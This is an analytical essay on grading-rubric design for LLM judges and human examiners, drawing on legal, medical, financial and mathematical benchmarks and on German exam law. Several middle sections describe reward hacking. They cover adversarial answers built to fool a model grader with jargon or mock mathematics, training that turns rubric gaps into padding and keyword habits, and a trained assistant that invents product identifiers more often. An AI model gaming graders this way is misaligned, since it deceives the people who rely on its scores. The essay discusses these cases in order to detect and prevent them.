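Before choosing a number, the experts had to choose one of six levels. A "critically important" criterion gets 8 to 10 points, an "important" one 4 to 7 and a "slightly important" one 1 to 3, and three "detrimental" levels use the same ranges in negative points. Some evidence from medicine suggests that written levels help. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, two models with a written severity rubric agreed on the severity of errors with a kappa of .662, while another pair without one reached .177. The rubric may not explain the whole gap, because the pairs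 differed.

Finance and law share four categories of criteria: practical utility, handling uncertainty, supplemental insight and following instructions. Their other categories reflect different professional concerns.

| Finance | Law |
|---|---|
| Financial accuracy | Legal accuracy |
| Process transparency and auditability | Application of law to the facts |
| Risk and regulatory disclosure | Risk and ethical disclosure |
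| – | Procedural correctness |

A finance answer earns transparency points for formulas, steps and data that let a colleague reproduce the calculation. The legal rubric instead assesses how the answer applies the rule to the client, and has a separate category for deadlines and formal requirements. Legal experts used weights near −10 and 10 more often than finance experts, which might reflect higher stakes or just different marking habits.

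In a sample finance question, a bank's treasurer asks for warning signs that the bank is running short of liquid assets, and for steps to take. The rubric has 17 criteria worth 124 points, 75 of them for practical utility. An answer earns 10 points for giving at least three numerical warning triggers and another 10 for defining the liquidity ratio correctly. There is no single final answer to compare responses against, because many sets of triggers would work.

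In a sample legal question, a man in New Hampshire faces a wiretapping charge for filming a police officer from his driveway, and his lawyer asks for the best defence before trial. Predicting that the charge will probably be dismissed earns 8 of roughly 150 points, or about 5%. Most of the other points are for stating the legal rules and applying them to the driveway, the search and the recording.

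This rubric also shows how hard it is to follow good rules for writing criteria. Akyürek and colleagues ask experts not to credit or penalise the same thing twice, but four criteria, worth at least 32 points together, all depend on the officer having no reasonable expectation of privacy. One negative criterion applies if the answer "mentions" defences that the expert considered seriously wrong here, such as suppression of evidence or the right to a speedy trial. Taken literally, it penalises an answer that mentions such a defence only to explain why it won't work.

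The wording of a negative criterion affects the score in another way. In the chest pain example, the author could replace "says the pain will probably pass", worth −8, with "does not say the pain will probably pass", worth +8. The same answer would then earn 14 of 28 points and score 0.50 instead of 0.30. To compare categories fairly, Akyürek and colleagues use a second formula:

normalised score = (points earned − lowest possible points) / (highest possible points − lowest possible points)

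With the original wording, this gives (6 + 8) / (20 + 8), which is also 0.50. But an empty answer scores 8/28, or 0.29, just for avoiding the error. The plain formula gives an empty answer 0, which is more sensible when the patient needed an ambulance.

On 101 tasks, two experts agreed on which criteria an answer met with a kappa of .589. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both now old, agreed with the experts at a kappa of about .60. The models therefore agreed with an expert about as often as another expert would, but this level of agreement still leaves many individual criteria in dispute.

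### Science and consulting: is a "reasoning" point a point for reasoning?

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) covers physics, chemistry, finance and consulting with 80 tasks of the kind a professional might hand to a junior colleague. It classifies 62.9% of its criteria as reasoning, 34.1% as extracting information and 3.0% as style. Each criterion is worth 1 to 4 points, depending on its importance, and none deducts points.

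An answer can meet a criterion labelled as reasoning without giving a reason. The published sample of one, from a task about financing vaccination campaigns, only requires the answer to state that vaccines are among the best and most cost-effective ways to spend money on health. The sample extraction criterion requires the answer to say that breaching a liquidity policy could hurt a fund's credit rating, which looks more like an inference. One pair of examples can't show how common such cases are, but the 62.9% share for reasoning measures how the experts labelled their criteria, not how many points depend on an argument.

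Even so, model graders found the reasoning criteria harder. Wang and colleagues measured the graders' agreement with experts by macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies the criteria that an answer met and those it didn't. GPT-4.1 scored 79.8 out of 100 on extraction and 74.4 on reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81.3 and 77.4. Human experts agreed with each other at a kappa of .912, far above the .589 in finance and law. People may find it easier to check whether an answer states a particular fact than to judge the quality of its advice.

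ProfBench also tests whether a grader favours the answers of particular AI systems. For each of three systems, Wang and colleagues take the percentage of criteria the grader marks as met and subtract the percentage the experts mark as met. The bias index is the difference between the highest and lowest of the three results.

| Grader | o3's answers | DeepSeek R1's answers | Grok 4's answers | Bias index |
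|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +5.5 | +4.6 | +5.0 | 0.9 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −14.5 | −2.1 | −0.7 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron Nano | −28.5 | −26.5 | −30.0 | 3.5 |

GPT-4.1 nano would lower o3's place on a leaderboard, and the index shows this. The last grader scores all three systems about 28 points too low, but its index is low because the error is almost the same for each. The index, like a correlation, is therefore more useful for rankings than for pass marks. Wang and colleagues subtract it from macro-F1 to get an overall score, and the last grader does badly on that score because its macro-F1 is only 59.3.

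### Mathematics: the answer alone proves little

An examiner grading a proof has to judge the argument. If students are asked to "Prove that 3 is the only prime with this property", the result is already in the question, so stating it can't earn points. If they are asked to "Find all such primes", they can often guess the result from a few small cases.

The International Mathematical Olympiad marks each problem out of 7, and a correct answer without an argument typically earns 0 or 1 of these points. Suppose the problem is to find all primes p for which p² + 2 is also prime. The answer is p = 3, since 3² + 2 = 11. An invented scheme in the Olympiad's style could be:

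| Step | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives p = 3 and checks that 11 is prime | 1 |
| Shows that p² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, for every prime except 3 | 3 |
| Derives that p² + 2 is then divisible by 3 | 2 |
| Notes that p² + 2 is larger than 3, so it isn't prime | 1 |

A student who tests every prime below 1,000 and finds that only 3 works gets 1 point, even though the answer is right and the evidence looks strong. The score is low because a pattern in mathematics can hold for many cases and then fail. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but when n is 40 it equals 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

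A proof can also reach the right answer through a step that doesn't follow. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, gives this as the main reason for grading intermediate steps as well as the final output. Suppose a student writes: "Every prime above 3 is odd, so its square is odd, so adding 2 gives a multiple of 3. That multiple is larger than 3, so it isn't prime." Each statement is true of primes above 3, but the third doesn't follow from the second, because 9 is also odd and 9² + 2 = 83 is not a multiple of 3.

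If the student also gives p = 3, a grader who checks only for the right statements would award 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 of the 7 points, while one who checks whether the student derived the divisibility would award 1, or perhaps 2 for the last remark. "Shows that" and "states that" are therefore very different criteria in mathematics, and a grader using a rubric built from "states that" criteria would miss the central mistake.

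Different proofs can earn full marks, even though the result itself is worth little. Another student could write every prime above 3 as 6k + 1 or 6k − 1, square it to show that p² + 2 is a multiple of 3, then check p = 2 separately. This proof deserves all 7 points, although it never mentions remainders after division by 3.

### Subject or habit?

Some of these differences come from the subject. A mathematical claim needs a proof, while a patient with chest pain needs the ambulance number more than the reasoning behind the diagnosis. But schemes within a single subject also differ a great deal, and the subject can't explain those differences.

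Some mathematics contests do the reverse of the Olympiad and give all the credit to the answer. In the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A blind guess is right one time in 1,000, compared with one time in two on a yes/no question, so a right answer is much better evidence that the student solved the problem. A program can also check the answer. The right weight for the result depends on how hard it is to reach without understanding, which varies from one question to the next.

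How much harm an error can do doesn't determine the scheme either, since medical rubrics treat errors differently. *PanCanBench* (2026), on pancreatic cancer, subtracts points for wrong statements. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) lists failures that cap the score at the lowest level. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) grades clinical notes with positive weights only, although a wrong dose in a note can also harm a patient. Medical rubrics sometimes grade reasoning too. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) includes a 19-point rubric for diagnostic reasoning, for tasks in which the examiner wants to assess the physician's thinking.

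Finance offers the most direct comparison, because two of the benchmarks cover it.

| | Akyürek and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Typical task | Answer a client's or professional's question | Write a report for a senior colleague |
| Points per criterion | −10 to 10 | 1 to 4 |
| Categories | Seven, including accuracy, auditability and practical utility | Extraction, reasoning and style |
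| Effect of a harmful statement | Can cost up to 10 points | Costs nothing unless it replaces a required point |

Differences between the tasks explain part of this, since a client may act on advice without checking it, whereas a senior colleague would check it first. They don't explain why one team divides finance into seven categories and the other into three.

The influence of habit is easier to see in how the benchmarks calculate scores. *ExecRubrics* (2026) observes that rubric systems, including these three benchmarks, still mostly add up weighted checklist items. Akyürek and colleagues took their scoring formula directly from HealthBench, so its use in finance and law isn't evidence that those subjects require it.

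Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, show that a medical benchmark can combine its criteria differently. Each of their 2,500 Chinese cases has 30 criteria of equal weight, and an answer gets no credit until it meets 10 of them:

credit = max(0, criteria met − 9) / 21

An answer that meets half of the criteria gets 6/21, or 29%. The threshold stops a model from collecting points for scattered remarks that don't add up to usable advice. It comes from 285 answers by physicians, which met 10.19 criteria on average. But the median was 9, so at least half of the physicians' answers would get nothing. Zheng and colleagues describe the threshold as a measure of coverage and don't claim it separates safe answers from unsafe ones. Their equal weights can't do that either, because an answer loses as many points for a missing courtesy as for a missing warning.

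In law, the weight given to the result also varies widely, from 40% in BenGER's short questions to about 5% in the wiretapping example. The purpose of the answer explains these shares better than the subject does. A yes/no question requires a decision, while the lawyer in New Hampshire already knows which outcome the client wants and needs arguments for it.

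## How do answers earn points for key terms without reasoning?

A scheme can reserve most of its points for reasoning and still give them to an answer that contains none, because an answer only has to satisfy the wording of each criterion. In the refrigerator case from the Thai bar examination, for example, two directors whom a company had just replaced bought refrigerators in its name, and the company has to pay because the seller acted in good faith.

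### One criterion in three wordings

Consider three invented answers.

- **Key terms:** "Section 1023/1, good faith, registration, publication in the gazette, protection of third parties. The company must pay."
- **Recited rule:** "Under Section 1023/1, a company cannot rely on a change of directors against a person in good faith. The seller was in good faith, so the company must pay."
- **Everyday words:** "The company must pay. It can't hold the change against a seller who had no way of knowing about it. On 1 March the gazette had not yet reported the change, so the seller had no reason to doubt the two men."

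A rubric writer could word the criterion on good faith in at least three ways.

| Criterion | Key terms | Recited rule | Everyday words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mentions good faith" | Met | Met | Not met, if read literally |
| "States the requirement of good faith" | Not met | Met | Met, if the grader accepts other words |
| "Explains which facts show good faith" | Not met | Not met | Met |

The first wording gives the weakest answer points for its key terms and can fail the best one. The second wording excludes the list, provided the grader doesn't supply reasoning the writer left out. It still passes the recited rule, which would fit any case about replaced directors. Only the third wording requires something specific to this case. An examiner who also wants students to know the rule can use the second and third together, with separate points for each.

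Few students hand in bare lists, but the same gap helps any answer that covers many issues. Suppose a rubric has five criteria of the form "mentions X". A student who picks out those five issues gets full marks, and so does one who names 30 issues because they can't tell which five matter. Longer answers then score higher even if the grader doesn't favor length, because each extra term might meet another criterion and never loses marks.

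Many items in the Chinese rubrics by Shi and colleagues begin with "Mention", but you can't tell from that verb alone whether an item requires a full statement or only a topic. In a copyright case about AI-generated images, one item requires the answer to mention that the images are intellectual achievements created by a human, which is a full statement. The item on originality only requires it to mention how the claimant designed the prompts and what earlier judgments demand. An answer could name both topics without deciding whether the images are original.

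That rubric also awards the points only if the steps come in the right order, starting with whether copyright protects the images. An answer that jumps straight to infringement doesn't earn them, but a list of terms in the right order still could.

### Literal or conceptual matching?

Shi and colleagues tell their grader to use the rubric's phrasing as the standard and look for identical or substantially identical expressions. The grader must not draw inferences or add information on the writer's behalf. In *QUBRIC*, a method for writing questions and rubrics to train language models, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tell their grader to give credit for a concept however it is worded. For example, an answer can meet a criterion containing the term "surface-area-to-volume ratio" by explaining that smaller objects have proportionally more surface.

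Literal matching helps keep a generous grader from completing a half-made argument. But it can deny the everyday answer a point for lacking the words "good faith", while giving that point to the list. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) warns that model graders can be sensitive even to harmless rewordings, and a literal instruction is likely to make this worse. Conceptual matching protects the everyday answer, but it makes the grader more likely to credit a concept that the text only hints at.

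The two prompts are more similar than this contrast suggests, since Shi and colleagues allow partial credit, and Zhang and colleagues forbid credit when the grader would have to fill gaps. The main difference is that Zhang and colleagues accept a concept that the answer directly implies, while Shi and colleagues accept only what it explicitly mentions. The Thai examiners disagreed in a similar way when Examiner B found the good-faith exception implied in an answer and Examiner A gave it minimal credit.

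Neither instruction prevents an answer from earning points for key terms alone. If the criterion is "mentions good faith", a list of key terms that includes "good faith" passes under both.

The balance between the two errors also depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues compared five graders with human labels on 100 judgments.

| Grader | Agreement with the human label | Undeserved points | Missed points |
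|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 75% | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83% | 16 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 15 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 1 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 1 | 18 |

The annotators saw the models' verdicts before deciding, which may have influenced them, and newer models may behave differently. But the errors are so lopsided that they are unlikely to be due to chance. An instruction that suits a strict model may be too generous for a lenient one.

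Zhang and colleagues also try to put the expected content into the criterion itself. "Explains that water expands when freezing because of hydrogen bonding" contains the explanation, whereas "gives a scientifically accurate explanation" leaves the grader to supply it. Four models agreed with Claude Sonnet 4 at an average kappa of .72 on criteria that contained the expected content and .61 on those that didn't, although only 59 of the 5,386 criteria lacked it. When the criterion contains the content, the grader only has to check that the answer includes it. A student can earn the point by memorising the sentence about hydrogen bonding, so better agreement between graders doesn't prove that the point rewards understanding.

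### A ban on buzzwords

The ban on buzzwords in Nagl and colleagues' prompt for full cases would not stop an answer from earning points by reciting the rule, because a definition is enough. That is reasonable for the points on legal knowledge. But the score bands for application are lenient too, since an answer with mostly definitions and hardly any application can still earn up to 7 of 15 points.

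The benchmark gives little evidence of how well the ban works, because Nagl and colleagues also told the AI systems that wrote the solutions to avoid listing names and buzzwords. Few solutions are therefore likely to have tested the ban.

Long but shallow solutions were a more visible problem. On the journal cases, they made up 20% of solutions from the most capable commercial systems, 5% from the cheaper commercial systems, and 14% from open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download.

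The grader evidently doesn't score every long text as thorough. But these figures rest on the grader's own scores, so they leave out any shallow solution that it wrongly scored as deep. The penalty is also modest, since a solution with half marks on application and depth loses 12.5 of the 100 points and could in theory still reach 87.5, a grade of 15 out of 18.

### Fluent nonsense before language models

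Automated graders gave credit for key terms without reasoning even before language models were used for grading. In 2014 Les Perelman of MIT and a group of students built BABEL, a program that turns up to three key words into a grammatical but meaningless essay. Commercial essay-scoring software gave these essays high marks. The scoring software predicted human grades from measurable features such as length, vocabulary and sentence structure. Good writing usually has these features, but a text can have all of them without making an argument.

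People are susceptible too. The law professors' grades in 1968 rose with the length of the answer, although longer answers may also have contained more law. In *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge research abstracts, and adding an irrelevant equation raised their ratings on average. Readers trained in mathematics, science or technology didn't show this preference, which suggests that expertise offers some protection against meaningless notation.

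### Do current model graders reward the words?

Nagl lists a preference for long answers among the known weaknesses of model graders. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no evidence of this preference when graders used an explicit rubric. Language models answered 24 open-ended exam questions and graded all the answer sheets three times, producing 3,456 grades. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the graders only 0.2%. But graders can agree because they share a weakness, and the answers were all genuine attempts at the questions, so the experiment doesn't show how the same graders would score a list of key terms.

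Nagl and colleagues tested whether the model favored solutions worded like the reference answer. For the 45 solutions that people had also graded, they used three standard measures of the words and phrases shared with the reference. This overlap correlated with the average human score at .68 to .72, probably because good solutions cite the same sections and use the same legal terms. But the model's score minus the human average correlated with overlap at −.43 to −.54, so the model's scores tended to fall relative to the human reviewers' as overlap increased.

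That is some evidence that the grader does not especially favor familiar wording, but the negative correlation could have another cause. A grader that uses a narrower range of scores than people do will mark good solutions too low and weak ones too high. Good solutions also overlap more with the reference, so the correlation would be negative even if wording had no effect on the scores.

A more direct test is to give the grader answers that don't deserve the points. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, using questions about images such as diagrams and tables. They had a language model write 1,000 defective answers, 250 of each of four kinds, and measured how often their grader gave undeserved credit. When a criterion has a definite value, the grader's model only extracts that value from the answer, and a program compares it with the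 expected one. They also tested the grader without the program, so that its model judged everything.

| Kind of answer | Undeserved credit with the program | Undeserved credit without it |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses the problem but gives no final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Fluent but off topic | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Plausible but wrong | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Written to trick the grader | 18.0% | 21.2% |

Fluency alone rarely worked. Answers that discussed the right subject without committing to a conclusion did much better, and so did deliberate tricks.

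One trick replaces the answer with technical language. When the question is which part of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam, the planted answer describes a "main heat exchange vessel" and adds that the exact label depends on the terminology, but never names the boiler. Another trick uses mock mathematics. When the question is which book in a price list is cheapest, the planted answer surrounds the prices with integrals and eigenvalues, then claims that the derivation confirms the result without naming a book. The model judge gave both answers full credit. Its written reasons noted that the name was missing but excused the omission. The program gave both answers zero because it found no name to extract.

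A score of zero is right for the boiler question, because it asks for a label and the answer omits it. But a check that requires the label would also fail the refrigerator answer, which explains good faith in everyday language without using the term. A program that searches for a term works best when the task is to name something.

The rates Yu and colleagues found show that a grader can be 95% accurate on ordinary answers and still be easy to exploit. They don't predict how often a law student would gain points by using jargon, because the researchers searched for tricks that worked on their grader and the expected answers were short.

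### Why training finds the gaps

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. If the score comes from a rubric, a gap in the rubric does more damage than it would in an exam, where a student who earns a few points with key terms just gets a slightly wrong grade. When a model earns those points by accident, training makes it more likely to use key terms the same way again, and after many rounds the habit can dominate its answers. That is why Yu and colleagues take even the differences of three or four percentage points in the table seriously.

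*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of gap in rubrics: a missing essential criterion and a criterion that is too vague. An answer that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia gets full marks if the rubric checks only the capital. In the vague case, a criterion asked for a definition of convergence without specifying what the term means, and a wrong definition received full credit.

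Their method looks for such gaps before training starts. One AI agent writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. Another agent then revises the rubric. The revision counts only if the defective answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewer finds that it keeps the other valid criteria. The cycle repeats up to seven times.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Rubrics written directly by a model picked the better answer in 70.1% of pairs on average, the best competing method reached 74.0%, and the repaired rubrics reached 77.1%. The repaired rubrics reached only 72.8% when the agents wrote sample answers without trying to exploit the rubric, so the deliberate cheating seems to help. But the test covers all kinds of defects and doesn't measure credit for buzzwords separately.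 The agents also all run on the same model, so there may be defects that none of them can exploit or repair.

An examiner can use this idea without agents by trying to write the lowest-effort answer that meets every criterion. If that answer is a list of terms, the criteria need rewording.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model with rubrics for broad, open-ended questions without closing the gaps in those rubrics. Its answers grew from about 14,000 to 22,000 characters, its hedging language more than doubled, and its rubric scores on questions outside the training set fell. When they rewrote the questions as specific scenarios, often with a length limit of a few sentences, answers grew by a similar proportion, from about 3,000 to 5,000 characters, but scores on new questions rose. Growing length is therefore a reason to read a sample of the answers, but it doesn't prove that the model is padding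 them.

### Tying the rule to a fact

The most direct remedy is to write the third kind of criterion from the start. Shi and colleagues give a good example from a case about a repair shop that kept a customer's phone. To sue, the customer must identify a specific defendant. Under the rubric, the answer should mention that the shop's address is clear, since the customer mailed the phone there. This criterion joins a legal requirement to the fact that satisfies it.

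For the refrigerators, the criterion could be "uses at least one fact to explain why the seller could not have known of the change". The words "at least one" let a student rely on any good fact, not only the date of the gazette. Without the word "explain", a student could earn the point by adding "gazette, 1 March" to the list of key terms. A grader can check whether the same passage would fit a case in which the seller had known about the change. If it would, the passage doesn't apply the rule to these facts.

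This remedy makes grading harder, because the model has to judge a connection instead of finding a phrase. It also doesn't stop a student from padding a good explanation with wrong ones.

### Deductions for false statements

Deductions make padding risky. In Shi and colleagues' drafting tasks, every wrong citation loses the writer 10 points, so they can't safely list every article that might apply.

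Zhang and colleagues found a similar benefit when they trained a shopping assistant. Its average helpfulness score was 54.8 when they trained it only on automatically checkable rewards, and 69.7 when they used criteria written for each question. But the rate of invented product identifiers rose from 11.3% to 29.5%, and the rate of repeated recommendations rose from 2.8% to 13.2%. Adding five general criteria aimed at such faults cut these rates to 7.7% and 1.6%, while helpfulness fell only slightly, to 68.8. These five criteria reward the absence of a fault instead of deducting points for it, but the incentive is much the same.

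A deduction for false statements doesn't lower the score of a bare list of terms, because a list asserts nothing that could be false. To penalize such lists, a scheme needs a deduction for irrelevance. BenGER has one in its part on issue spotting, where a solution that examines many irrelevant side topics gets at most 4 of 10 points, the lowest band. Graders need to apply such a penalty carefully, since a topic missing from the reference answer may still be relevant.

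### Quoted passages checked by code

A quotation check stops a grader from crediting sentences the student never wrote. The grader must copy the passage that earns each point, and a program rejects the point if that passage isn't in the answer.

The program used by Yu and colleagues is the closest tested method to a quotation check. It compares the value that the model extracts from an answer with the expected value, but doesn't check whether the extracted value appears in the answer. On answers written to trick the grader, criteria that went through the program received undeserved credit in 21.4% of cases, compared with 13.7% for criteria that the model judged directly. The comparison is exact, so the weak point is probably the extraction, where the model can supply a value that the answer never gave. A quotation check would address that weakness, although the audit didn't measure its effect.

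In the same study, undeserved credit on these criteria rose from 21.4% to 27.6% when the extracting model was shown the expected value. This suggests hiding the expected wording from that model when the criterion allows it.

Even a perfect quotation check establishes only that the quoted words are in the answer. The list of key terms passes because it contains "good faith" verbatim. A sentence that the student goes on to reject also passes, such as "One might think that the seller acted in good faith". The program can't determine whether the quoted passage supports the point, whether its legal claim is true, or whether the student understood it. It also can't check a decision to withhold a point, because a grader that finds no matching passage has nothing to quote. A sound argument in unfamiliar words can therefore lose points without the program flagging it.

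## How can a grader credit a sound argument that the reference answer lacks?

In Germany, examiners may not mark a defensible solution as wrong because it differs from the expected one, if the question leaves room for different views and the candidate argues the solution consistently and with weighty reasons. The Federal Constitutional Court set this rule in a 1991 decision on exams that control entry to a profession (BVerfGE 84, 34).

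### What the court decided in 1991

Rozek's 2023 article on the constitutional basis of examination law, *Prüfungsrecht als konkretisiertes Verfassungsrecht*, describes this as a sharp break with earlier practice. The Federal Administrative Court had let examiners decide even whether an answer was right or wrong. No general rule stopped them from marking a correct answer wrong, and courts stepped in only when the misjudgment was glaring.

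The Constitutional Court relied on the freedom to choose an occupation and the right to effective protection by the courts. An entrance exam may keep out people who lack the minimum knowledge for a profession, but failing someone for a defensible answer doesn't serve that purpose. Courts therefore must check whether a rejected answer was defensible, with expert witnesses if necessary.

A third principle, equal chances for all candidates, limits that check. Examiners judge each script against the many others they have marked, but a court sees only the script of the person who sued. To regrade it, the court would have to invent its own standard, and that candidate would be graded differently from everyone else. Courts therefore let examiners judge how persuasive and well organised an answer is, how difficult the task was and how much a mistake should count.

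Someone can also give incomplete reasons for a defensible view. A student who argues that Anna must keep the grey sofa, but ignores that the seller could easily sell it to someone else, may earn fewer points than one who addresses that objection.

*Nachprüfung der ersten juristischen Staatsprüfung* (2020), a ruling by the administrative court in Würzburg (VG Würzburg), shows how little the rule helps many candidates. A woman repeating the first state examination had received 3 points on each of six papers, one below the pass mark, and had no attempts left. In many of her objections, she praised parts of her own work or called a gap forgivable, and the court left such judgments to the examiners. She also argued that she could skip one section of the Civil Code because it plainly didn't apply. The court said examiners could expect her to discuss it because the claim it belongs to was a main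 part of the task.

On another paper she had checked requirements irrelevant to the question, and she argued that this shouldn't count against her. The court disagreed because the passages were misplaced and showed a poor grasp of how the rules fit together. It added that rewarding them would have been unfair to candidates who had rightly left them out. The court, which ruled against her on all six papers, also held that anyone who calls a rejected solution defensible must give specific reasons.

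A grader that follows this law has to decide both whether a view is defensible and how well the student argues for it. A single score for "agreement with the solution" conflates these two decisions.

### How a single reference answer causes the error

Suppose the reference answer says that Anna may return the sofa because the seller can offer it to the next customer. A student argues that she must keep it because the seller built it only after she asked for grey and bears the risk that nobody else wants that colour. To a grader who compares the two texts without assessing the argument itself, the different decision, the missing point about the next customer and the argument that the reference lacks all look like faults. Under BenGER's scheme for full cases, the student could lose most of the 45 points available for the result, application and depth combined.

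A human examiner can recognise a good solution that nobody foresaw. Nagl adds that German law treats a point scheme as an aid, so the examiner may depart from it. A program that adds up a model's verdicts can't depart from the scheme unless somebody has written the exception into it.

According to Nagl, BenGER's grader disagreed with the human reviewers most on presentation and on results reached by a different path from the reference answer. The reviewers had the same rubric and reference answer, so the grader must have used them differently. The prompt had told the grader to give defensible alternatives comparable points, but results reached by a different path were still among the main sources of disagreement. This finding doesn't establish that the grader was too strict or that the reviewers were right.

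Some reference answers do mention alternatives. In a sample solution from Universität Heidelberg, a man supplies and installs windows in a building. The writer treats the agreement as a contract for work, in which the man owes a finished result, but accepts that a student with good reasons might apply sales law instead. The writer adds that this choice affects later steps, including whether the man also has to remove windows when he fixes a defect.

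A sample solution from Universität Frankfurt is less open to other arguments. It examines whether an attack was treacherous, one of the features that can make a killing murder in German law. Treachery requires an unsuspecting victim, and the writer finds that the victim suspected nothing. A student who disagrees would need convincing arguments, which the writer thinks would be hard to find. Yet the writer rejects treachery for other reasons, so that student would reach the same conclusion by a much weaker argument. A grader therefore can't tell whether an argument is sound just by checking whether its result matches the reference answer.

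Such notes cover only the alternatives that the writer thought of, and a rubric drawn from the reference answer may leave them out. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Rubricon*, a method for generating rubrics with language models. They tried having one model compare an answer with an expert's and list the first answer's flaws, which another call then turned into new criteria. These criteria tended to treat the expert's particular details and choices as requirements. They give no figures for how often this happened, but they warn that such criteria risk penalising valid alternatives, and they left the step out of their method.

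One of the method's filters would not reliably catch such criteria. It removes a criterion if a weak model's answers meet it more often than a strong model's answers do, by more than 10 percentage points. If the expert made an unusual choice that neither model made, both models fail the criterion every time, so the gap is zero and the filter keeps the criterion.

An expert's answer may not be a good model for other answers. Tkachenko and colleagues found that the human-written responses in the medical benchmark HealthBench did not score highly on its physician-written rubrics, so they used these responses as examples rather than as model solutions.

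### When one answer decides whether the next question arises

An alternative can also change which questions a student has to answer. In Nagl's example, question A, worth 4 points, decides whether step B, worth 6 points, comes up.

In Anna's case, A could be whether she may return the sofa, and B could be how much money she gets back. Suppose an invented section 13 entitles the buyer to a refund of the price, minus the cost of any damage they caused. Anna paid €900 and tore a cushion cover that costs €60 to replace, so her refund is €840. If she has to keep the sofa, there is no refund to calculate. Whether choosing grey counts as a specification is still open.

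| Student | Step A (4 points) | Step B (6 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Argues soundly that grey was a specification, answers "no" and stops | Can earn all 4 | Does not arise, so the student neither earns nor loses points |
| Misreads 9 March as 19 March, answers "no" and stops | Loses points for the date | The missing refund follows from the "no" and is not a second mistake |
| Misreads the date and answers "no", then calculates the refund in case that is wrong, but overlooks the torn cover | Loses points for the date | Loses points for the cover |

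The second student has made a follow-on error. Nagl cites a 2018 ruling by the administrative court in Braunschweig that penalising such an error again is double counting and not allowed. According to a 2024 ruling from Lüneburg, the examiner decides how much weight the error still carries.

The third student has added what German lawyers call an auxiliary opinion (*Hilfsgutachten*), which answers later questions on the assumption that an earlier answer was wrong. Overlooking the torn cover is unrelated to misreading the date, so it counts separately. If the task asks for an auxiliary opinion, every student, including the first, has to calculate the refund.

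A zero for step B would hide these differences. The first student didn't need the step, the second cut it off by mistake, and a fourth might have answered "yes" and then run out of time. Nagl therefore wants the rubric to record why a step is missing and to separate "not applicable" from "not met". Otherwise the grader may penalise a lawful path for leaving out steps it didn't need, or credit work the student never showed.

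### Four points out of what?

If a grader can mark step B "not applicable", the rubric's designers still have to decide how to set the total. They can keep it at 10 for everyone, or count only the steps that arise in the student's approach.

| Student | Points | Out of 10 | Out of the points on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", no mistakes | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| "Yes", full marks for A and half for B | 7 | 70% | 70% |
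| Defensible "no", no mistakes | 4 | 40% | 100% |
| Defensible "no", one point lost | 3 | 30% | 75% |

A flawless answer that takes the valid short path gets 40% of the 10 points. If the pass mark is half the points, the student fails even though no examiner has called the "no" wrong.

Rescaling to 4 removes that penalty but creates a different problem. The student with a flawless "no" now gets the same 100% as one who also calculated the refund correctly. The student who lost a point on the short path scores higher than the one who argued step A perfectly and then got half of B. Losing a point at A also lowers the score by 25 percentage points on the short path, compared with 10 on the long one.

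The incentive is easy to work out. Let a be the share of A's points that a student can earn with either answer, and b the share of B's points. With rescaling, "no" scores a and "yes" scores 0.4a + 0.6b. "No" is the better choice if

a > 0.4a + 0.6b, which means a > b.

So any student who expects to do worse on the refund than on the right of return gains by answering "no". With a total of 10, "no" scores only 0.4a, so "yes" is better for anyone who can earn marks on B. Under either total, students can lose marks by choosing the answer they find more convincing.

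Rescaling is even harder to defend for the student who misread the date, because it can give that student a higher mark than one who did more work. If the mistake costs one point, this student gets 3 out of 4, or 75%. The student who made the same mistake but went on to the refund might earn 3 points for A and 4 for B, which is 7 out of 10, or 70%.

Nagl concludes that the examiner must set a rule that gives both paths comparable chances to score, with points weighted for equal performance rather than equal length. The cleanest way is to request an auxiliary opinion in the task itself, because everyone then works through both steps and is marked out of the same total of 10. This takes students more time, and it can't be done once they have sat the exam.

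Another way is to offer points for additional analysis on the short path. If the seller's terms offer a voluntary exchange within 30 days, a student who says "no" could earn up to 6 points for examining whether Anna can use it. That is fair only if analyzing the exchange is about as demanding as analyzing the refund, which no formula can establish.

### Writing the alternatives into the rubric

When a dispute affects only the result and the reasons for it, a single criterion can cover both sides. For the sofa, the criterion could be "Supports its view on the choice of colour with the wording or purpose of section 12, and answers the best argument on the other side." Students can earn the points whether they say "yes" or "no". This also avoids the problem with result points, because neither answer earns anything by itself.

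A criterion that names no result can still favour one side. "Explains that grey was one of ten standard colours" credits the best fact in favour of "yes", which a student arguing "no" would mention only to answer it. On a settled question, a neutral criterion is a mistake because it credits a well-presented wrong answer as readily as the right one. The examiner therefore has to decide beforehand which questions are open.

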